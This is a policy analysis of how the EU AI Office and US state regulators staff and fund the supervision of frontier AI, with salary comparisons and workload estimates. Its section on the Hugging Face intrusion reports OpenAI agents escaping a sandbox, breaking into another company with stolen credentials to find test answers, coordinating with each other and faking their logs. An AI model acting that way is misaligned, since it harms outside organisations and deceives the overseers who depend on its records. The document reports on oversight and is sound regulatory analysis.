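The UK civil service has already accepted a compromise, in which technical specialists receive an allowance on top of their ordinary base salary. The UK institute's most senior specialists have a base salary of £76,475, which is 31 percent of Anthropic's lowest London salary, and the allowance raises their pay to 58 percent of that salary. If the AI Office added 75 percent to basic pay at grade 14, which is within the range of the British allowance, a specialist would earn about 106,000 euros. That is still only a third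 of OpenAI's minimum, but it would make the Office competitive with the UK institute, which has hired some of the Office's staff.

The institute has built a much larger technical team than the AI Office, though the allowance may not be the main reason. It can recruit foreigners, and from the start it had more money and unusual freedom from civil-service procedures. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it was set up to work like a startup within government. The institute is also not a regulator, so its staff can publish research and collaborate with developers without having to consider fining them later. Because the institute had all these advantages at once, its success is not evidence of how much higher salaries alone would help the AI Office recruit.

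Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico, according to tportal, that the Commission should offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. Longer contracts would cost little extra per year and suit candidates from universities, where permanent jobs are scarce. They would help less with people who want to spend two years in government and then return to industry, because these candidates value a quick hiring decision more than a job guaranteed until retirement.

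Secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, avoid both the pay scale and the recruitment test. The UK institute uses them, and the Commission can borrow national experts from member states. But the member states are struggling to find AI specialists themselves and have few to spare. Frontier developers employ many, but borrowing staff from them would create the conflict of interest that a supervisor has to avoid.

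Faster hiring procedures may be the cheapest improvement. The Commission has taken one step by collecting applications for the 2027 posts before the money is available, so that it can interview people as soon as a post opens. Whether this works depends on how many of the best applicants are still available by then.

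## Expertise from outside the payroll

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 outside experts to advise the AI Office. They have already helped the office write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no public sign that they have used their main power, which is to issue a formal alert about a risky model. The Commission has also offered contracts worth about 9 million euros for help in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. In the United States, California and Illinois have passed laws on private auditors.

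A supervisor that cannot hire enough specialists has several ways to use other people's:

| Source of expertise | Who pays | Who chooses the expert | What the expert may see | Who answers for the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the EU's Scientific Panel | Commission, for some tasks | Commission | Developers' documents, if the AI Office agrees | The panel advises and the Commission decides |
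| Technical contractor | Commission | Commission, by tender | Released models, and whatever the Commission can share | Commission |
| Expert appointed to evaluate a model | Commission | Commission | The model, including its source code | Commission |
| Private auditor | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | What the law or the contract makes the developer show | The auditor signs the report and the state decides whether to act |
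| Another public institute | Its own government | The institute | What the developer has agreed to show it | The institute, though the supervisor must still prove its own case |

### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts, and the European Commission has filled all 60 places the rules allow. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to evaluate models, which models count as posing systemic risk, and what those risks are. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and lists members including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian machine-learning researcher, and Miles Brundage, an American who worked at OpenAI until 2024.

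Neither Bengio nor Brundage is listed as an EU national, so on that basis neither could apply for a staff job at the AI Office. The panel has looser rules, but at least four-fifths of its members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. According to the Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members do.

Each of these countries should also have at least one member, if it has a suitable candidate, and no more than three. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would all have an expert on the most advanced models. He urged the Commission to use the exception that lets it leave out a country if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. Malta and Cyprus each have one member, but that alone doesn't show that the quota kept out better candidates.

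Members of the scientific panel have no fixed hours. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asks them to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them, comment on documents and put in "the necessary effort" to finish their tasks. If all 60 members worked two days a month, which is only an assumption, their combined time would equal that of six or seven full-time staff.

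The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, and only if it has appointed them as rapporteur (the person who leads the task) or contributor. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors, so every member would have paid work only if 20 tasks ran at once. Neither document gives a daily rate, which depends on the Commission's general rules for outside experts.

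National authorities can also ask the EU's scientific panel for help. The AI Act as adopted allowed charging them a fee for this, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The AI Office decides whether the panel has time for each request. If the Office approves many, it could have fewer experts available for its own work.

**Conflicts of interest.** During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research funding in the field from the past five years, plus larger current investments and close relatives' relevant interests. The Commission publishes the declarations. Past work for a developer does not in itself disqualify anyone.

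The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, thinks these rules cannot work. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, which makes conflicts of interest impossible to manage. It warns that providers will successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial. Zenner considers some ties acceptable because the best researchers often have industry grants or contracts to test models. He thinks it is enough for the panel to have a decent number of members without ties and to be impartial as a group.

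The ICCL's warning matters most when the panel makes an allegation about a particular model, since the provider then has a reason to sue. The Commission can exclude members with declared ties from such a task. But in a narrow field such as biological weapons, it may quickly run out of members who know the subject and have no ties.

### How an alert reaches the AI Office

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can also do so if a model appears to meet the conditions for systemic risk, for example because its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The procedure has five steps:

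1. Members prepare the alert, which they can do on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority of the panel, at least 31 of 60 members, votes for it.
3. The panel sends it through a secure channel. The alert must name the provider's point of contact and give the facts and reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received an answer.
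5. The Office either closes the alert or informs the European AI Board, where member states sit, and uses its powers against the provider. In the second case, three panel members advise it on the measures.

Members appear to be unpaid for alerts they write on their own initiative, because the AI Office has not requested the work. Yet members are most independent of the Office when they write these alerts. Finding 31 votes could also take longer than the two weeks the Office has to respond.

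Panel members may find evidence harder to get than votes. A rapporteur who wants a developer's documents needs the approval of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must show that the task is impossible without them. The AI Office can refuse the request, and if it agrees, only the rapporteur and contributors may read the documents, for a limited time. Members who merely suspect a problem will often have to rely on public information and their own tests of released models.

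The European Commission's account of the scientific panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention any alert. The panel has very probably not issued one, though it could have done so confidentially, because the rules on publication cover its opinions and recommendations but do not mention alerts.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission took applications for the panel until September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, which left two months of that year for alerts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

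The panel has been more useful as an adviser. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. This is a good use of part-time experts, since someone who knows how developers monitor their models can suggest a precise question in an hour. Reading the answers takes far longer, and the Office's own staff must do it unless the Office gives panel members access to the answers.

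### Contracts for testing dangerous capabilities

The Commission also buys technical work. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* reported on 2 May 2025 that the Commission had opened a 9 million euro tender. The money comes from the Digital Europe programme, which also pays for much of the AI Office's contract staff, and bids were due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

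The tender has six parts. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. The sixth is for software to run evaluations. A forum post, *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, lists 1.8 million euros for CBRN, 2 million for cyberattacks and 1.8 million for loss of control. These are the amounts on offer, and the signed contracts may be for less.

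FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors provide further expertise: GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the work over three years:

- workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to an attack, and at what point the risk becomes too high;
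- tests based on those scenarios, and a standard way to report the results;
- attempts to get dangerous help from models despite their safeguards;
- regular briefings for the Commission on new models, incidents and safety measures.

FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, but it does not name the lead contractor there.

The European Commission will keep some of the new tests private, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. This is an advantage over published benchmarks, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

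The CBRN contract is small for so much work. If it is worth the full 1.8 million euros, six organisations share about 600,000 euros a year. That would pay for six people at the Commission's average cost for contract staff, or fewer than two researchers at OpenAI's lowest advertised salary. The award was also slow. FAR.AI announced that it had been selected nine months after the tender opened, and six months before the AI Office could compel providers to cooperate.

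A contractor can test a released model much as any customer can. For deeper access, the Commission can appoint outside experts under Article 92 of the AI Act, including members of the panel. A provider that refuses them access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's rules on models.

The European Commission's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, asked providers about independent external testing, among other things, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

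Christoph considers the pool of qualified people even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The same names recur. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Alessandro Abate, the Office's scientific adviser, both sit on the Scientific Panel.

The panel's independence rules concern ties to AI providers, so they don't exclude people from FAR.AI, which is a contractor of the Commission. But a panel member could then be advising the Office on tests that their own organisation is paid to build. The Commission has to consider conflicts of interest each time it assigns a panel task, so it can give that task to somebody else.

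### Private auditors in California and Illinois

American states have instead turned to private auditors to examine developers or their systems. California's governor signed two laws on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that provision.

Outside auditors also need oversight. The 2025 version of AB 1405 made the Government Operations Agency, which includes California's Department of Technology, responsible for enrolling AI auditors and taking complaints about them. SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. The signed laws may divide these tasks differently, since legislators can rewrite a bill until the final vote.

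California's legislative leaders and governor agreed on the state budget in June, before either law was signed, so any new posts for checking auditors would normally have to wait for the next budget, which starts in July 2027. SB 53 likewise took effect six months before its funding started. In the meantime, an agency could open a register with existing staff, but registration would be weak evidence that an auditor is competent.

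An auditor can easily check a developer's records to confirm that it ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, but judging whether those tests were any good takes the same rare skills that the supervisors lack. Illinois will benefit most from the audits if the agency that receives the reports has someone who can tell whether a finding shows that the tests were good or only that they were run.

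Companies usually hire and pay their own auditors, as they do for their financial accounts. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to avoid finding too many problems, and a state without technical staff is unlikely to notice what the audit missed.

### Help from other public institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test frontier models, and in 2024 they agreed to cooperate on testing. Their results could save a supervisor a lot of work. But neither institute enforces the European or state laws, so their cooperation doesn't by itself give the AI Office, Cal OES or the DFS office any results.

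Christoph describes an international network whose members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. The network is developing common evaluation methods and documentation standards. That work could help the AI Office design its own tests, but it does not amount to an agreement to share results for a particular model. Developers might well object to such an agreement, and some might give the British institute less early access to their models if its findings could lead to a fine.

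Some expertise already passes between public bodies through the contractors they hire. According to SecureBio (2026), the company had a contract with CAISI for biological evaluations before it won its share of the EU work. The AI Office therefore benefits from experience that the American government helped pay for, even if the American results stay confidential.

### Can a weak supervisor check its contractors?

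The main objection to relying on outside experts is that an authority needs its own experts to supervise them. Without in-house expertise, it can't write a good contract, recognise a poor report or decide between two specialists who disagree. California's DOJ, for example, can pay consultants from its SB 53 budget, but somebody in the department has to know what to ask them.

Defenders of outside review point out that regulators in other industries have long relied on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their company's designs on the agency's behalf. British financial regulators can make a bank pay for a report by an outside specialist. The AI Act also relies on private bodies to assess some high-risk AI systems. These "notified bodies" must be independent of the provider, and a national authority designates them, as Marcelin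 explains.

The best-known failure of relying on outside expertise is the FAA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX, much of which the agency delegated to Boeing. The aircraft had new flight-control software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. The FAA had far more engineers than any AI supervisor has, but it had left so much of the review to Boeing's staff that its own did not understand this critical part of the aircraft.

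Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to pay private auditors of their own choosing to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a trial published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed the arrangement for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

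The trial partly answers the objection. A supervisor can catch a dishonest or careless auditor by paying a second one to repeat a sample of the work, even if it can't do all the work itself. This could work for AI evaluations that produce a score, provided the second evaluator has the same access to the model. It would work less well for judgements, because two evaluators can agree that a model failed a biology test but disagree about whether they tried hard enough to get it to pass. Pollution measurements rarely lead to that kind of dispute.

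The EU's arrangement has some of the features that worked in Gujarat. The Commission chooses and pays its contractors, and its AI Safety unit has technical staff who can question their results. California and Illinois could copy the central fund and the repeat checks, but they would need a few people of their own who understand evaluations well enough to choose the sample and settle disagreements.

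## What developers file and whether the staff can review it

If eight large developers each file a confidential risk summary every three months, Cal OES receives 32 a year, which two people can easily read. Checking whether a developer's claims about a new model are true takes much longer, at about 140 hours per model on modest assumptions if reviewers work only from documents, and about 1,100 hours if they repeat the main tests. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face, but California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to the state. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026.

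### How many documents to expect

Neither state has published how many large developers it supervises. California has no official list because developers do not register there. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, still listed which companies to cover among the choices facing the state. New York's list will not be complete before registration closes on 1 January 2027.

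The Future of Life Institute rates nine leading AI companies in its safety index, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some of them may fall below the state thresholds, so eight large developers is a reasonable assumption. If each also releases three new or substantially modified models a year, the yearly totals are as follows:

| Filing | California | New York | EU |
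|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use risk | 32 | 32, but 24 in 2027 | No separate filing |
| Safety framework | 8, published | 8, published | 8, sent if all sign the Code of Practice |
| Report on a new model | 24, published | 24, published | 24, sent if all sign the Code of Practice |
| Registration or notification | None | 8 at first, then at least 4 a year on average | One for each new model with systemic risk |
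| Incident report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

New York's total is lower in 2027 because the summaries for the last quarter are not due until January 2028. In the EU, a provider must notify the AI Office "without delay" when one of its models counts as posing systemic risk, according to EUbusiness. The AI Office also supervises providers of less capable general-purpose models. These providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

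The framework counts are minimums. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Incident reports are the hardest filings to predict. In California, members of the public can use the same reporting system as developers, and a developer can amend its report as it learns more, so one incident may produce several documents. Cal OES may also learn of the most urgent incidents after another agency does, because a developer can send the 24-hour warning to the police and has 15 days to report to Cal OES.

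AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can probably write most of its documents once and use them in all three states. Unless the states share the work, officials in each one will review much the same text.

### Totals that are secret or not yet due

Cal OES accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure portal, but its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives no totals. The first figures on incidents, which will be anonymised and aggregated, are due in the agency's annual report on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must begin similar reports on warnings from developers' employees on the same day. New York's first report is due a year later.

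California's annual report needs to cover only the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The law doesn't require the agency to disclose how many internal-use summaries it received or which developers failed to send one, so the public may never learn either.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. By then the law had applied for seven months, and on the default schedule eight developers would have owed Cal OES 16 summaries.

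### Two people and 32 summaries

After leave and training, a full-time employee has about 1,700 working hours a year, so the two Cal OES positions provide about 3,400. How much of that the summaries take depends on how carefully somebody reads them:

| Time per summary | Hours for 32 summaries | Share of the two positions |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 256 | 8 percent |
| One week | 1,280 | 38 percent |
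| 106 hours | 3,400 | 100 percent |

The two employees therefore have enough time to review the summaries. Even if there were 15 developers and each summary took a week, they would have almost 30 percent of their time left for incident reports and the annual report to the Legislature.

They may also get help from the agency's cybersecurity centre. The portal is on the centre's web page, so its staff probably handle some of the filings. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the guide *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford, has since moved to Cal OES, so the agency now employs at least one person who has studied frontier AI policy. It is unclear whether he holds one of the two SB 53 positions.

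A Cal OES employee can learn something even from a summary by comparing it with the previous quarter's summary and with the developer's published framework, which must also cover internal use. The employee would notice within an hour or two if the developer had stopped mentioning a test that it used to run.

But SB 53 sets no minimum length or content for the summaries, and it doesn't give Cal OES the right to see the assessments they summarize. A developer could send two vague pages every quarter, and the agency could do little more than ask for a better summary, however many employees it had.

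### How many hours one model takes

The main public document about a new model is usually its system card, in which the developer describes the model, its tests and its safeguards. California lets developers use it as their transparency report. The work of checking one has three parts, with these assumptions:

- **Reading.** Two people read a card of 200 pages at three minutes a page, which takes 20 hours.
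- **Checking the claims on paper.** The card contains 20 claims about catastrophic risk. A specialist spends six hours on each, looking at how the developer ran the test and whether the result supports the claim. This adds 120 hours.
- **Repeating the tests.** For each of four risk areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, two specialists spend three weeks testing the model themselves. Each area adds 240 hours, and all four add 960.

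Reading and checking on paper take 140 hours per model, and repeating the tests in all four areas brings the total to 1,100.

The Commission's contract for CBRN tests suggests that 240 hours for an area is not too high. The contract would pay for about six people, who would work 10,200 hours a year, or 425 hours for each of 24 models. Some of that time goes on workshops, briefings and designing the tests, so the two figures are reasonably close.

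The following table starts from a paper review of 24 models a year and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Hours per model | Hours per year | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 3,360 | 2.0 |
| 400 pages instead of 200 | 160 | 3,840 | 2.3 |
| 12 hours per claim instead of 6 | 260 | 6,240 | 3.7 |
| 48 models a year instead of 24 | 140 | 6,720 | 4.0 |
| Reviewers repeat the tests in one area | 380 | 9,120 | 5.4 |
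| Reviewers repeat the tests in all four areas | 1,100 | 26,400 | 15.5 |

Repeating the tests in all four areas makes the supervisor's workload almost eight times as large, while the length of the system card hardly affects it.

Staff who review only the developer's documents can spot a badly designed test or a conclusion that the developer's own numbers do not support, but they cannot tell whether a number is wrong or whether the developer left out a test with an embarrassing result.

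The average number of staff doesn't account for specialization. A biologist can't take over the cyber tests during a busy month, so a supervisor that covers four areas needs at least four kinds of specialist, even if one area provides only half a job's work. Two generalists at Cal OES would have almost exactly the 3,360 hours needed for a paper review of every model, but they would lack much of the knowledge it requires.

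A supervisor could save time by retesting only a random sample of models. Repeating all the tests for six of the 24 models takes 5,760 hours, the same as repeating one area's tests for all 24. Random sampling is probably better for enforcement, because a developer could not predict which of its claims the supervisor would check.

Officials in California and New York have no right of access to unreleased models and could test released ones only as ordinary customers. The AI Office does have such a right, and the Commission is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic has also offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes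 the AI Office.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers.

Mondaq dates the EU's information requests to 29 August, which is too late. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement, which Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

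**What the Office asked.** Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

- The first was about safety and security. The Office asked how providers protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor models after release.
- The second was about copyright and training data. It went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

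Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 companies only to the second set. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, applied it to both subjects together. Both can be right if nearly all the recipients got the copyright questions and only a few got the safety questions. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which cover evaluations, risk reduction, incidents and cybersecurity.

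The Commission did not name the companies. Virkkunen said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The list of recipients therefore does not reliably show which companies worried the Office most. A developer with a very capable model may have received no request because its staff were already answering questions informally.

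The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of AI systems, as opposed to models, do not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. Requests to model providers under Article 91 are stricter, according to Mondaq, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

Each request must set a deadline, but the Commission has not published these deadlines. By 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. The deadline for most companies probably fell in September or early October, less than seven weeks after the requests went out.

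The replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their quality, but they can estimate the workload. If each of 30 replies on copyright takes a week to review, that is 1,200 hours. If eight providers also answered the safety questions, and each answer takes as long as a paper review of a system card, that adds 1,120 hours. The total, about 1.4 years of one person's work, would fall to two units that had 72 people at the end of July, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

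Lawyers can check most of the copyright replies, but only technical staff can tell whether the monitoring a provider describes would have detected an agent breaking out of a test.

The Office, with help from its Scientific Panel, later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their control. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a news agency report on cash.ch, probably describes this request and contrasts it with the earlier round, in which the Commission had named no companies. By early December the Commission had apparently not announced a fine, a formal model evaluation or a corrective order based on the replies.

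That is not slow for a first investigation of this size. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the providers with the most capable models. The August round instead covered many companies on copyright, though those requests took little effort to send and needed little technical work.

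According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. It decides when to make its own requests, but it cannot control how many complaints arrive or when.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026 AI agents (AI systems that take many steps on their own towards a goal) broke out of an internal test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The case gives an idea of the evidence a supervisor would have to examine in a serious incident.

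OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and reached the internet, according to KQED. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials, among other methods, to get into its systems. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

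Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. METR reported on 26 August that the board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would take 1,167 hours. That is about four months of full-time work for two people at Cal OES, or less than a week for the AI Safety unit's staff of about 40. In practice, investigators would search and sample the messages, but the faked logs make this harder because someone has to compare what an agent recorded with what the computers show it did.

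OpenAI traced the attack to its tests on 20 July, so METR and Redwood had at most 37 days to work on the case. If five people worked on it full-time for five weeks, this one incident took about 1,000 hours of work, about as many as repeating the main safety tests for a new model. The team may have been smaller or larger.

Even this investigation left out much that a supervisor would want to know. It covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A lawsuit over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework could depend on these questions.

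### What each supervisor received and did

Cal OES concluded that it was not entitled to a report on the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply.

The fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, is harder to rule out. The California law excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", which KQED takes to cover OpenAI's test. On a stricter reading, the exclusion does not apply, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack and had not asked them to fake their logs.

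The definition would still require that the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. An official can only judge that by understanding what the agents did and what they might do in a more dangerous setting, which is technical work. Cal OES may well have reached the right answer, but this was one of the first decisions under the law that required more than legal expertise.

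If OpenAI had filed a report, it could have been very short, and SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand the 70,000 messages. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is unclear whether Cal OES was one of them.

The California DOJ is investigating the hack. The Attorney General announced the investigation himself, so he did not need a referral from Cal OES. His staff can seek documents from OpenAI. The investigation may be the first real test of whether eight positions and a consultant budget are enough for a technical case against a large developer.

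The DFS office had no role, because New York's law was not yet in force. A similar hack next year would raise the same question in New York, where the developer would have only 72 hours to decide whether to report it.

**The AI Office** could not yet compel OpenAI to do anything in July, although the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025. Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence". On 1 September Regnier said that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal incident report in Brussels. The further questions to both companies came only in the autumn.

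California may soon change its reporting threshold. On 18 September Governor Newsom asked Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency how the state could make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later he presented recommendations that include wider incident reporting, independent safety testing and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

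OpenAI also supports a wider rule under which developers would monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face hack would fit that description.

A wider definition would greatly increase the work at Cal OES. Random Lengths News refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Handling 36 such reports a year at 100 hours each, a tenth of the time assumed for the Hugging Face case, would take 3,600 hours. That is more than the two positions have together, and the staff would also have summaries to read. The power to order a shutdown would require people on call who understand a model well enough to decide within hours.

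### Faster releases and AI-assisted review

The workload for checking models grows in proportion to the number of releases. If eight developers each released six models a year instead of three, repeating all the main tests would take about 31 people instead of 15 or 16. The developers would still file 32 quarterly summaries a year, although each summary might have to cover more models.

Findings also lose value because they arrive late. In California, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so any review starts after customers have begun using the model. Four specialists would need about seven weeks to do 1,100 hours of work. If the developer replaced its model every two months, they would finish a week or two before the next one arrived. They could still reuse their tests, and a finding that the developer's methods were poor would apply to the next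 model too.

AI tools can help most with reading. A language model can search 70,000 messages for mentions of stolen credentials, list every difference between two versions of a framework, or find the claims in a long system card. If such tools halved the time for reading and checking on paper, a paper review would take 70 hours instead of 140, but a full review would only drop from 1,100 hours to 1,030, a saving of 6 percent. To make a large difference, AI would also have to take over much of the testing. That is plausible, since much of that work is writing and running code, but specialists would still have to design the tests and decide whether to believe the results.

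Confidentiality also makes it harder to use AI tools for the review. Cal OES must restrict access to the internal-use summaries, but the best AI tools come from the companies it supervises. Using one could expose a developer's weaknesses to a competitor, or a company's model could end up reviewing that company's own filing. The agency could instead run a freely available model on its own computers, but that model might be less capable, and someone would have to maintain it.

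With the same tools, a developer can produce a longer system card with little extra effort, and anyone can send Cal OES a convincing but false incident report. The law lets the agency ignore reports from the public, but someone still has to read them to decide which ones can safely be set aside.

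## How large a supervisor needs to be

The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030, more than twice as many as its two supervising units had in July 2026. Similar figures in the press very probably repeat this estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute employs about 250 people, but it cannot punish developers. More staff would let the EU's AI Office run more investigations at once, but would not by themselves give it senior evaluators, earlier access to models or wider legal powers.

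### The estimate of 160 staff

Christoph cited the recommendation on 18 May 2026. By his account, Pour Demain found that the staff and budget planned for the AI Office appeared inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Pour Demain reached that view before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the estimate cannot include the work that the summer's incidents created.

The target of 160 covers only staff who supervise general-purpose models, so comparing it with the 145 people in the whole Office would overstate the Commission's progress. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Safety unit had 38 staff and the Regulation and Compliance unit 34. The target is about four times the size of the AI Safety unit and a little over twice the size of both units together. The compliance unit also works on other parts of the AI Act, so the fairest staff figure to compare with the target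 is between 38 and 72.

Even with the about 40 posts planned for 2027, the two units would be about 50 people short of the target. At the Commission's average costs, a staff of 160 would cost 16 million euros a year if all were contract agents and 30 million if all were officials.

Christoph gives the total without the tasks and hours behind it. An invented staffing plan, which is not Pour Demain's, can still show which assumptions matter most for a number of this size:

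- full tests of 24 models a year, at 1,100 hours each, take 15.5 people;
- 12 serious incidents a year, at 1,000 hours each, take 7;
- four formal investigations at a time, with six people on each, take 24;
- checks on 30 providers of less capable models, at 100 hours each, take 2;
- guidance, technical standards and international meetings take 10;
- management and support, at one person for every five others, take about 11.5.

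The total is 70 people. The next table changes these assumptions and includes the extra managers and support staff each time:

| Assumption changed | Total staff |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| 60 less capable providers instead of 30 | 72 |
| 36 serious incidents a year instead of 12 | 87 |
| 48 models a year instead of 24 | 89 |
| Eight investigations at a time instead of four | 99 |
| All four changes together | 137 |
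| All four changes, and nine people on each investigation instead of six | 165 |
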